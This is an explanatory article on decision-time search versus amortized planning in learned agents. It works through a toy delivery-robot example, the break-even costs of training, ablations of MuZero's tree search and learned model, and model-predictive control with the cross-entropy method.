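# Decision-time search and amortized planning in learned agents

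## Planning at the moment of action and planning in advance

In artificial intelligence, planning means using a model of the world to compare courses of action before taking one. A learned agent, a program that acquires its behaviour from data or from trial and error, can do this at two times. In decision-time planning, it plans afresh whenever it has to act, as a chess program does when it searches through possible continuations before each move. In background planning, it plans during training and stores the results in a neural network that later produces an action directly from the current situation. Both can lead to the same behaviour in familiar circumstances, but they differ in how much computation each decision takes and in what happens when circumstances change.

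### A delivery robot and five rooms

A robot starts in room S with a parcel. One-way corridors lead from S to A and B, and from each of those to both G and H. The robot loses points for each corridor it uses: 1 from S to A, 3 from S to B, 2 from A to G, 5 from A to H, 2 from B to G and 1 from B to H. It earns 10 points for bringing the parcel to G and none for bringing it to H, and the run ends when it reaches either room.

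The reward is the points gained or lost at each step. The robot's world model predicts what follows from an action. In this building, it is a list of the six corridors, with the room at the end of each and the points lost in getting there. A policy maps the current situation to an action (or to probabilities over actions), so here it assigns a corridor to each room. A value function estimates the total future reward from a state. Outside such toy cases, these terms are used more loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds "world model" applied to dynamics models, video generators and learned simulators, and adopts a broad definition that includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Planning depends on a narrower part of that definition, predicting what an action leads to.

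Suppose the robot plans by lookahead. In S, it uses the model to trace all four routes. Going through A to G yields 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 points, going through B to G yields 5, going through B to H yields −4, and going through A to H yields −6. The robot moves to A, looks ahead again, compares 8 points for G with −5 for H, and goes to G. It made six model predictions in S and two in A, for a total of eight for one delivery.

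A robot that plans in advance can work backward from the end of the route. It can earn at most 8 points from either A or B, so in S the corridor to A is worth −1 + 8 = 7 and the corridor to B is worth −3 + 8 = 5. The robot stores three entries (in S go to A, in A go to G, in B go to G) and discards the calculation. It needs only six model predictions for all its deliveries, and it follows the same route as the lookahead robot. The saving is trivial with two choices per step and only two steps, but exhaustive lookahead grows exponentially with depth. At ten steps deep, the first decision alone would take 2,046 predictions.

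If the corridor from A to G is closed, the lookahead robot only needs that corridor removed from its model. Its best remaining route then goes through B and earns 5. The robot with the stored policy still walks to A and stops at the closed corridor. Correcting the entry for A is not enough, because only H can still be reached from A, at a loss. The entry for S must also change, because its value depended on A's.

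If the corridor is reopened and the goal changes instead, so that the parcel is due in H and reaching G earns no points, the list needs no correction because every corridor still leads where it did before. Lookahead with the new reward finds the route through B to H, worth 6 points. None of the stored policy's three entries is still correct. The table gives the best move from each room, with its value in brackets.

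| Room | Original task | Corridor from A to G closed | Parcel due in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | to A (7) | to B (5) | to B (6) |
| A | to G (8) | to H (−5) | to H (5) |
| B | to G (8) | to G (8) | to H (9) |

This example slightly favors lookahead, because the robot's model was right about the change. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says that search at decision time lets an agent cope with unfamiliar states and recover from errors in its model or its policy. The example supports this for errors in the policy, but for errors in the model only if some observation corrects the model. If the closed corridor is still on the robot's list, lookahead in S picks A, just as the stored policy does. A new shortcut missing from the model is even harder to handle. The robot can notice a closed door when it reaches it, but its plans never include a corridor missing from its list, so it may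 not find the shortcut for a long time.

As a compromise, the robot could store only the values of A and B, 8 points each, and look one step ahead from its current position, which takes two predictions per decision. After the change of goal, it still goes to A because of the old values, but there it compares the two final corridors under the new payoff and goes to H. It ends with 4 points, where full lookahead gets 6 and the old policy gets −3. After the closure, the robot goes to A because the stored value is still 8, but the only way out leads to H, for a total of −6. A shallow search over stored values therefore adapts to some changes and fails on others, depending on whether the outdated number is within the steps it searches or is a stored value at the edge of the search.

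### Definitions, and agents that mix them

*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes decision-time planning as a computation that outputs a single action for the current state. The agent usually discards the values it computed along the way. In background planning, the agent uses experience simulated by the model to keep improving a stored value function across many states, then acts by querying that function for the current state. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines background planning by its effect, as planning that does not immediately improve the agent's next decision.

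Reinforcement learning researchers usually reserve the term "decision-time planning" for agents that query an explicit world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops that requirement, so the term can also cover a network that plans without a separate, built-in model.

Alver and Precup define both decision-time and background planning as procedures that take a model and a policy and return a policy that is better according to that model. The new policy may not be better in the real environment, as their gridworld experiments show. They gave two simple agents a series of ten handmade models that placed the goal in different cells. The models ranged from one whose best policy was the worst possible in the real grid to one whose best policy was optimal there. The decision-time agent simulated runs under a fixed policy and picked the most promising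 action, which is one step of policy improvement. The background agent solved each model completely. The decision-time agent did better with misleading models, and the background agent did better with good ones. In another experiment, the agents learned their own models, and the goal moved after 25 episodes. Both before and after the move, the decision-time agent led at first and the background agent then overtook it.

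The apparent advantage of planning in advance, even under a changed goal, may reflect how much the agents planned as much as when they planned. The more fully an agent plans with its model, the more the model's quality affects its performance. When neural networks replaced tables and the decision-time search went deeper, the decision-time agent instead matched or beat the background agent, whose value function suffered from training on flawed simulated experience. The decision-time agent did significantly better on test grids that differed from the training grids, because it could still improve on its trained policy while acting. The grids were small and their solutions easy to learn, so these results are more useful for explaining the mechanisms than for predicting the size of the effect elsewhere.

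Most current agents do both kinds of planning. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, searches with a learned model before each move and also trains a policy network on the results of its searches. Dreamer instead plans in advance by training a policy on simulated experience, and then acts without searching.

Moving computation from the moment of use into training is called amortization, a term borrowed from accounting. According to *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), the term came into optimization from variational inference, a statistical method for approximating probability distributions. In the tutorial's formal definition, the problem for each context x is to find the y that minimizes an objective f(y; x), and the exact solution is written y*(x). A conventional solver computes y*(x) from scratch for every x, while an amortized method trains a network on many contexts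 to predict it directly. In control, x is the state, y is the action, and f is the negative of the action's value, so a policy is an amortized solution to a family of problems, one for each state.

One way to train such a network is to have it reproduce a slower solver's solutions, which is called distillation when the solver is a search. The other is to score the network's own proposals with f and adjust the network to lower the score. Amos also distinguishes fully amortized models, which have no access to the objective once trained, from semi-amortized models, which still evaluate it and typically refine their answer over several rounds. The robot's three stored entries are fully amortized.

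Amos's definition includes a probability distribution over contexts. Training fits the network to contexts that are likely under that distribution, with no guarantee of good answers in others. Similarly, the robot's policy was perfect for the building it was computed for, but might not work in another.

### When training pays for itself

The attraction of amortization is speed. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network produced solutions to a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Whether the speed is worth buying depends on how often the agent will use it. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025), which concerns language-model agents that learn from a more expensive teacher, gives the break-even point as a formula that carries over directly:

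N* = C / (s − p)

Here C is the compute used once for training, s the compute per decision by search, p the compute per decision by the trained policy, and N* the number of decisions after which the totals are equal. If search makes 1,000 model calls per decision, the policy makes one network evaluation that uses as much compute as one call, and training uses as much as 10 million calls, then N* = 10,000,000 / 999, or about 10,010 decisions. This is close to 10,000 because the compute used for training would have been enough for 10,000 searches.

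The break-even point is sensitive to s. If 100 calls per decision would have been enough, it rises to about 101,010 decisions. This is plausible, since planners that search with world models commonly use one large fixed budget for every task. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) reports cases in which a reduced budget achieved the same overall performance as the full one, and comparing amortization with an oversized search makes it look better than it is. If the building is altered every 5,000 decisions and each alteration requires complete retraining, a policy that needs 10,010 decisions to break even never does. Partial retraining would reduce this problem if it took much less compute.

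Published break-even points come mostly from work on optimization rather than agents, and they vary widely. *EnerGNN* (2026) trains a network to speed up constrained optimization. On one benchmark, a type of knapsack problem, preparation took 18.1 hours, and the network made up that time after about 125 problems, which implies a saving of nearly nine minutes on each. Running a conventional solver to produce training examples took 14.7 of those hours, since distillation has to run the slow procedure before it can replace it. On an auction problem, the conventional solver was already faster than the network, so there was no break-even point. In drug design, *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) puts the break-even point at roughly 100 to 150 molecular scaffolds, depending on the rival method.

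*Neural Dual Bounds* (2026) reports less encouraging results from using networks to supply starting points for an iterative solver. The networks saved enough computation to offset their training in only 5 of 30 combinations of problem and method, and two of those five needed 15,278 and 26,968 queries to do so.

The formula also assumes that both methods give equally good answers. *Neural Dual Bounds* handles this by counting the iterations needed to reach a fixed accuracy. Agents often lack such a common standard. If a policy decides a thousand times faster but somewhat worse, there is no single break-even point until someone specifies how to weigh the loss in quality against the time saved.

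### Three tests of separation

The robot's lookahead procedure is clearly separate from its list of corridors, but the division between planner and world model is less obvious in a trained agent. If one planner serves every domain, the agent can plan only within what its world model covers. An agent whose model contains nothing about chemistry cannot plan a synthesis, however good its planner is. If training has instead stored finished plans in a policy, limiting the world model does not remove them.

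If the planner and the model are cleanly separated, each still works when the other changes. One test is to replace the planner and keep the model. The robot passes this test because exhaustive lookahead and the calculation from the far end use the same list and find the same route. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to a learned model of several simulated control tasks. It freezes the model and replaces a search that samples and refines many action sequences with a trained controller that proposes one plan and corrects it. Predictions per plan fell from 45,000 to 20, and the controller matched or exceeded the search's success rate. More than one planner can therefore use the model's knowledge. The result does not show that the controller is a general planner, because it learned its corrections by training through that particular model.

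The converse test is to replace the model and keep the planner. Given the floor plan of another building, the lookahead robot can deliver parcels there at once, while the stored policy is useless. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) kept the same planner but continued training the world model for 500 episodes after the dynamics of its test environments changed. The resulting agent outperformed an otherwise identical one with a frozen model. *AdaJEPA* (2026) updates the model after every action, before the agent plans again. Both are mild versions of the test because they revise the old model for the same kind of task. A planner for every domain would have to work with a model of something quite different.

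Replacing the model may not be enough to move a decision-time planner to a new domain. In Alver and Precup's definition, the planning procedure takes a policy as input along with the model. In systems such as MuZero, that policy is a trained network that directs the search before the search has evaluated anything. If the model is replaced but the old network is kept, the first simulations will explore moves that were good in the old domain. The search may recover with enough simulations, but the amount it needs measures how much domain knowledge was in the planner.

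The remaining test is to change the goal while keeping the same world model and planner. Whether this is possible depends on whether the reward function counts as part of the model. Zhu ties rewards to the task and predictions to the environment, so a new goal leaves the world model unchanged. Alver and Precup include the reward function in the model, so by their definition a new goal means a new model. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) introduces DynaGoal, a benchmark for planners with world models, which changes goals and also the geometry of the environment. Failures under new geometry may come from the model's predictions, so the goal changes provide clearer evidence about the planner.

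An agent can handle a change of goal without planning. Zhu defines a policy as taking the task as an input along with the history of observations, so a stored policy can cover several goals. The robot could keep six entries, one for each combination of starting room and destination, and switch between G and H by looking up the right one. But it would fail on the first parcel addressed to B. Success after a change of goal is therefore evidence of a planner only when the new goal lies outside what training covered.

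## MuZero with its tree search removed or replaced

MuZero contains a world model, a search and a policy network, and researchers can remove or replace one without changing the others. But training adjusts MuZero's networks together, so parts that are separate in the code may still depend on one another. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero as a successor to AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero searches using the actual rules of the game, whereas MuZero learns a substitute for the rules from play. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in all three games and set a record on a standard suite of 57 Atari video games.

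### One decision, step by step

MuZero uses three learned functions. The representation function h turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a latent state, which is an internal numerical summary. The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a value estimate v and a policy prior p, the network's initial probabilities over actions.

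s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

Here h and g form the world model, while f supplies the policy and the value function.

To choose a move, MuZero encodes the current situation once and makes s⁰ the root of a tree. It then runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows the tree one latent state at a time and spends most of its effort on promising branches. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation has three stages:

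1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the search follows existing branches until it picks an action that it has not yet tried.
2. **Expansion.** The function g predicts the reward and latent state that follow from that action, f evaluates the new state, and the search adds it to the tree.
3. **Backup.** The search passes the result back to the root and updates the statistics of every action on the path.

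Each simulation calls g at most once, however deep it goes, because the tree already stores the earlier predictions. It uses the value estimate at the new state instead of playing the game to the end.

The search uses the real game only at the root, to exclude illegal moves. Deeper in the tree, g and f must have learned which moves never occur. The search does not treat the end of a game specially and can continue past it, so the networks have to learn that nothing changes after the game ends.

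In each state s on the way down, the search selects the action a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

c = 1.25 + log((N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652)

Q(s, a) is the average result of the simulations that have taken a in s, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(s, a) is the policy prior. N(s, a) counts the visits to a, and N(s) is the total over all actions in s. The factor c grows very slowly, reaching about 1.29 after 800 visits. Everything in the formula except Q(s, a) makes up an exploration bonus, which is proportional to the prior and shrinks as a is visited more often.

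Suppose a state has three actions with 16 visits in total. Then c · √N(s) is about 5.0, and action A's bonus is 0.70 × 5.0 / 11 = 0.32.

| Action | Prior | Visits | Average result | Score | Score with equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.25 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.43 |

The search selects A, although A has the worst average result. With equal priors, the order would reverse, putting C first by a wide margin. If the averages didn't change, C would not get its second visit until the 25th selection, by which time A would have 16 visits and B 7. The prior only delays C, but the delay can effectively rule C out when the whole budget is 10 or 25 simulations.

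Suppose that the simulation through A returns 0.72. The backup raises A's average to (10 × 0.50 + 0.72) / 11 = 0.52 and its visits to 11. In general, when a simulation adds a state l steps below the root, the result that reaches the root is

G = r¹ + γr² + … + γˡ⁻¹rˡ + γˡvˡ

where the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

After its last simulation, MuZero chooses an action using the visit counts at the root rather than the averages, since an average over one or two visits may be misleading. It raises each count to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. If the final counts are 30, 15 and 5, a T of 1 gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a T of 0.5 gives 78%, 20% and 2%. In Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues lowered T from 1 to 0.25 over the course of training, so MuZero increasingly chose the most-visited action.

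### How search results become training targets

MuZero stores the games that it plays this way. In training, it takes a stored position, encodes it, and applies g to the next five actions that it actually played. At each step k, it compares three predictions with what it recorded:

loss = Σₖ [ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ)]

The policy target π is the set of visit probabilities from the search at that later position. The reward target u is the reward that the agent received. The value target z is the final outcome in board games, while in Atari it is the sum of the next n discounted rewards plus the search's own value estimate n steps ahead. (The full loss also includes a penalty on large network weights.)

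The policy term in the loss trains the policy network to match the search's output. The network's improved prior then guides the next search, which produces better training targets. Researchers call this cycle expert iteration.

MuZero can also repeat a search on an old position, using its latest networks, and train on the new result. In DeepMind's (2020) Atari tests, this variant, called MuZero Reanalyze, used the learned model 90% of the time to re-plan past episodes. With 200 million frames of play per game, it reached a median score of 731%, where 100% is the level of human testers. The best earlier agent without a world model reached 431% on the same amount of data.

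Schrittwieser and colleagues also found early signs of how much the policy network had learned from search. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches of up to 10 seconds, though it had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, the benefit of extra search was much smaller and leveled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero already played well there with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. The team also compared MuZero's training with Q-learning, a method that learns action values without search. On Ms. Pacman, a network of the same size trained by Q-learning improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. This comparison changed the learning objective and removed the search at the same time, so it cannot show which change made the difference.

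### Removing the search from one job at a time

MuZero uses search to produce policy targets, to choose moves during training, which determines the situations its networks learn from, and to choose moves after training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) examined these uses separately on eight tasks. Four were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified Ms. Pacman with computer-generated mazes called Minipacman, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The others were Go on a 9×9 board and three simulated control problems: swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand.

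The experiments used four reduced versions of MuZero. Versions that didn't use tree search to compute policy targets looked only one step ahead with the model. Scores are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Version | Policy targets | Moves in training | Moves after training | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one-step lookahead | policy network | policy network | 46.7% |
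| Learn | tree search | policy network | policy network | 68.5% |
| Data | one-step lookahead | tree search | policy network | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | tree search | tree search | policy network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | tree search | tree search | tree search | 100% |

Going from One-Step to Learn+Data adds almost 44 points, and search after training adds fewer than 10. On a typical task, then, most of the benefit of planning ended up in the policy network. The results for single tasks are much less uniform. The table starts with the tasks that lost most when Learn+Data had to play without search:

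| Task | Learn+Data | Learn | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 32.6% | −0.1% | 27.7% |
| 9×9 Go | 55.5% | 48.8% | 34.5% |
| Humanoid | 87.7% | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| Sokoban | 88.1% | 69.4% | 0.0% |
| Ms. Pacman | 92.5% | 46.0% | 57.7% |
| Cheetah | 94.8% | 88.8% | 75.7% |
| Minipacman | 96.8% | 67.6% | 104.9% |
| Hero | 100.3% | 91.9% | 109.4% |

Acrobot and Go are the tasks that needed search after training. Without it, the Acrobot score fell from about 620 to 203, and the Go agent won 40% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur-level program, compared with 72% for full MuZero. Hamrick and colleagues did not count Sokoban among the tasks that benefited strongly, and the agent's 88.1% without search does look close to full strength. But it left 15% of the puzzles unsolved, compared with 3% for full MuZero.

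In Acrobot, where rewards are rare, the Learn version earned none, presumably because a policy network acting alone never found a reward for the search to work from. It did earn some once Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reconstruct observations, so a poor model was part of the problem. In Sokoban, the Data version learned nothing. Search chose its training moves, but one-step lookahead was too weak to produce useful targets. By contrast, agents did best in Hero and Minipacman when search was used only to choose training moves.

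A larger search after training did not consistently improve performance either. On every task except Go, Hamrick and colleagues gave the trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, compared with standard budgets of 10 to 50. Performance improved slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban and fell on Minipacman. At 625 simulations, the median result was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the standard budget, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulate in longer searches.

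Training did not require deep search. Hamrick and colleagues limited the tree to a depth of 1, 2, 3 or 5 and measured how well the policy network played without search. The limit made little difference on most tasks, and a depth of 2 gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. Greater depth still helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but it hurt performance in Minipacman. Using the selection formula only at the root and sampling actions from the policy prior below it worked as well as the full search except in Go. The number of simulations mattered more. Increasing it strengthened the policy network on every task up to a point, after which performance declined on many tasks. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations per move were enough to learn well.

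### Replacing the model and replacing the planner

The same study tested separation by replacing parts of trained agents. In one experiment, Hamrick and colleagues kept MCTS but replaced the learned model with the environment's own simulator, whose predictions are always correct. This is again a mild test, since the task stayed the same. The planner worked with the simulator, but budgets of 25, 125 and 625 simulations raised scores by a median of only about 2 percentage points over the standard agent. The exception was Ms. Pacman, where the score more than doubled at 625 simulations. Part of that gain may be unfair, however, because the simulator also reveals facts hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

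The other experiment replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. This happened with the simulator as well as the learned model, so wrong predictions of the next state cannot be the main cause.

Replacing MCTS with breadth-first search changes the results because the two planners use the value function differently. This version of breadth-first search ignores the policy prior and scores each action by the highest result below it, whereas MCTS averages those results. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations evaluate each action once, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. But the value function learned from positions that MuZero reached in its own play, which seldom included the consequences of bad moves, so its estimates for positions that follow bad moves can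 be far too high.

Suppose one of the five moves is good and has an accurate value of 0.8. The other four are bad, but each has a 25% chance of being estimated above 0.8. The probability that at least one of them looks better than the good move, leading breadth-first search to choose a bad move, is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. MCTS is less vulnerable to these errors because a bad move with a low prior gets few visits, and MuZero chooses moves by visit count. An exact simulator does not help because it corrects the positions but not their estimated values.

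The delivery robot's two planners needed only its list of corridors, but MuZero's planner also needs a value function and a policy prior, which adapted to each other in training. Hamrick and colleagues switched to breadth-first search only after training, whereas LePlanner's controller had trained with the model it would use. Training the value function alongside breadth-first search would have exposed it to more of the positions that such a search visits. The collapse is therefore better evidence about exchanging planners in a finished agent than about breadth-first search in general.

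Hamrick and colleagues also trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones, some of the same type and some of a different type. When search used the learned model, performance improved very slightly up to 125 simulations, then dropped sharply. Search helped more when it used the simulator, especially for agents trained on few mazes. Performance still leveled off far below what training on the test mazes would have achieved, and it was declining by 3,125 simulations. Even with a perfect model, search could not make up for a policy prior and value function learned on other mazes. Hamrick and colleagues also noted that if the policy and value function do carry over to new situations, it is unclear why the model is still needed.

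### A model accurate only for familiar behavior

Replacing MuZero's learned model with the simulator made little difference. The learned model may have been nearly as good as the simulator, or the policy prior, which directed the search in both cases, may have kept the search away from situations the model predicts poorly. To find out which, researchers had to test the model on behavior that MuZero does not favor.

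MuZero never has to predict the next screen or board position. It has to predict rewards, values and search policies, and its latent states can leave out everything else. The theory behind such models is value equivalence, which Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2020. It rests on the Bellman update, which computes the value of a state from the next reward and the value of the state that follows:

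(Tπ v)(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Here E is the average over the actions that policy π might take in s. A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if it gives the same update as the real environment for every pairing of a policy with a value function. When the update is extended over an unlimited number of steps, the model must give every policy in the set its true value. If the set contains all deterministic policies, planning with such a model is guaranteed to find the best policy.

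There is no such guarantee for a smaller set. A model of the robot's building could give the stored policy its correct values (7 from S, 8 from A and 8 from B) and still be wrong about both corridors to H, because that policy never uses them. The model would be adequate until the robot had to deliver a parcel to H. MuZero's model is also limited when the goal changes, because g predicts the rewards of the original task and the latent state may have dropped information that those rewards did not depend on.

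He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far value equivalence holds in practice. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the discounted rewards that the agent would really receive with those that the model predicted:

error = |Σₖ γᵏ(rₖ − r̂ₖ)|, for k = 0, …, h − 1

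For MuZero's own behavior, the model's errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew steadily with length, even within the 5 or 10 steps used in training. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

He and colleagues then evaluated every action sequence of a fixed length (eight steps in Cart Pole, four in the other two tasks) and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. They also used models from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage, and early models had large errors on later, better policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning because a search cannot find a better policy if the model's estimate of that policy's return is wrong.

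To see the effect on planning, they took the value function out of the search and let simulations continue with random actions in the model. They ran this search with the policy prior and with equal probabilities for all actions, in both the learned model and the true one. Without the prior, search in the learned model worked to some degree in Cart Pole, though much less well than in the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior and enough simulations, search in the learned model beat the policy network by a limited margin in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but it never did so in Breakout.

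This version of the search relies more heavily on the model than MuZero's own, which stops at a new state and uses the value estimate. Simulations could run for 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, though the models had trained on sequences of 10, 10 and 5 steps. Search without the prior partly worked only in Cart Pole, where simulations exceeded the training length the least, so some of the failure may come from length rather than unfamiliar actions. Length cannot explain the errors for unlikely sequences of four or eight steps, because these were no longer than the sequences used in training.

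He and colleagues concluded that, besides saving simulations, the policy prior keeps the search close to actions that MuZero has often taken, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that the model made smaller errors along simulated paths when the prior guided the search. They speculated that the model may contribute mainly by giving the networks a richer way to represent policies and values, and less by finding new plans.

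Hamrick et al. kept MuZero's value function but discarded the prior and supplied a perfect model, and their breadth-first planner failed. He et al. kept the learned model but discarded both the prior and the value function, and planning failed in two of three tasks. MuZero's search procedure can run with any model, but its success in a trained agent depends on the learned parts being reliable in much the same situations.

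### Later MuZero-style agents

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero agents with an added decoder, which turns latent states back into pictures of the game and so makes the model's errors visible. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded boards stayed close to the real ones for the first few predicted steps and became blurry by about 20. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, small moving objects such as the ball or the ghosts blurred or disappeared, and predictions drifted from the real game beyond the five steps used in training. Errors were also generally larger in positions from early in training, which the finished agent no longer reached.

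These results support the earlier findings about accuracy and also show that board games are easier to model than Atari. Guei and colleagues are more positive about planning, reporting that search corrects many of the model's errors and keeps play strong, though very large trees still weaken it. Schrittwieser and colleagues, however, saw play in Go improve with searches a hundred times longer than in training. Guei and colleagues used much smaller networks and trained with 16 simulations per move in board games instead of 800, so the point at which extra search becomes harmful may depend on how the agent was trained.

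The agent in *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) learns options, which are sequences of actions that the search can treat as one move. A network proposes one option for each state and extends it for as long as the combined probability of its actions stays above 0.5. If each action has a probability of 0.8, the option stops after three actions, because 0.8³ is 0.512 and 0.8⁴ is 0.41. The dynamics function predicts the result of the whole sequence in one call, so a search with the same number of simulations can look further ahead.

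On 26 Atari games, options of up to three actions raised the mean score from 923% to 1,054% of the human level, and the agent beat its MuZero baseline in 20 games. *James Bond* and *Up'n Down* account for about 65% of the increase in the mean. The median, which is less sensitive to a few very high scores, rose from 328% to 392%. With options of up to six actions, the median was only 330%, while the mean was 1,026%.

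*OptionZero* partly revises the view that deeper search adds little in Atari. Options of up to three actions raised the average tree depth from 14.5 to 20.7, and most scores rose too. In Hero, though, the average depth fell from 22.3 to 17.1 while the score increased from about 13,600 to 19,100, so depth alone does not explain the improvement. Options lowered the score in some games, such as Bank Heist, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the dynamics function did not learn the outcomes of so many different action sequences well. They used options in both training and play and, unlike Hamrick and colleagues, did not measure the two separately, so the gain could come from better training data, better targets, better decisions during play, or all of these.

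*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) still presents MuZero as a standard combination of a latent world model with decision-time search, in which search results guide training. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) examines when search is worth its time by training agents to set their own planning budgets in environments that keep changing while they plan. The search must predict the environment's state when the chosen action takes effect, and it uses a perfect simulator to do so. It therefore avoids the model errors that He and colleagues measured, and the results do not show whether a learned model could support the same kind of planning.

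## Model-predictive control and the distillation of its planner

MuZero's search picks from a short list of moves. A robot that sets 20 motors at once, each to any value in a range, has no such list, and even limiting each motor to five settings would leave about 95 trillion combinations. Planners for such robots usually use model-predictive control (MPC), which adjusts the values of the next few actions to make the predicted outcome as good as possible.

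### One plan for every step

At each time step, MPC looks for the action sequence a₀, …, a_{H−1} that maximizes

J = Σₕ γʰ R(zₕ, aₕ) + γᴴ V(z_H), for h = 0, …, H − 1

zₕ₊₁ = d(zₕ, aₕ)

H is the horizon, the number of steps in the plan. The world model consists of d, which predicts the next state, and R, which predicts the reward. V is the terminal value, an estimate of the total reward after the plan ends. MPC executes only the first action, observes the result and plans again. This discards most of each plan, but every new plan starts from the machine's actual state rather than the one the model predicted.

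An accurate value function can replace a long planning horizon in MPC. Suppose a cart stands 1 meter to the right of its target. A command u moves it by u meters, up to 1 meter in either direction, so its position changes from x to x + u. The reward for each step is −[(x + u)² + u²], and γ is 1. If MPC plans one step without a terminal value, the best first move is −0.5. With two steps it is −0.6, with three −0.615, and longer horizons approach −0.618. A one-step plan also gives −0.618 if it uses the correct terminal value, which is −0.618x² near the target.

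### One round of the cross-entropy method

Calculus solves the cart's problem, but planners with neural-network models usually search by sampling. The cross-entropy method (CEM) keeps a probability distribution over action sequences and moves it toward the ones that score well. For a two-step plan, let both moves start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and suppose CEM samples these six sequences:

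| Sequence | First move | Second move | Positions reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.5, 1.1 | 3.87 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.08 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.88 |
| D | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1, 1.4 | 3.27 |
| F | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4, 0.9 | 1.58 |

CEM keeps the best three (B, C and D) and refits the distribution to them. The new means are −0.47 and −0.27, and the standard deviations shrink to 0.25 and 0.34. The plan made of the two means has a cost of 0.64, which is lower than that of any sample and close to the minimum of 0.60, reached with moves of −0.6 and −0.2. The next round samples from the narrower distribution. After the last round, the cart makes the first move and CEM starts again from the new position.

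A closely related method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), uses weights that rise exponentially with the score. In this example, at a temperature of 0.2, D would get 61% of the weight, C 28% and B 10%.

Both methods need only predictions from the model, so the planner is easy to separate from it in software. *Bellman* (McLeod, Stojić and colleagues, 2021), a toolbox for building such agents, lets users replace a neural-network model with a different kind of model without rewriting the planner, though the planner may not find good actions with the new model.

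### Why the horizon stays short

A model's errors compound because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose a model adds a new error of 1 centimeter at every step and the machine's dynamics multiply any existing error by 1.5. The prediction is off by 4.75 centimeters after three steps and by 113 centimeters after ten. If the dynamics halved existing errors instead, the total would never exceed 2 centimeters. Long plans are therefore riskiest for unstable machines, such as walking robots.

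A shorter planning horizon H makes the plan depend more on the terminal value, which may also be wrong. In *TD-M(PC)²*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a worst-case bound on the planner's loss that includes both model error and value error. As H increases, the model-error term grows, while the weight on the value error, γᴴ, shrinks. The whole expression is multiplied by 2/(1 − γᴴ), which also shrinks. With γ = 0.99 and rewards and values at their maximum, going from 3 steps to 10 multiplies the model-error term by 3.2 and divides the outside factor by 3.2, so these two changes roughly cancel. The bound therefore explains the trade-off but does not show that longer plans are worse.

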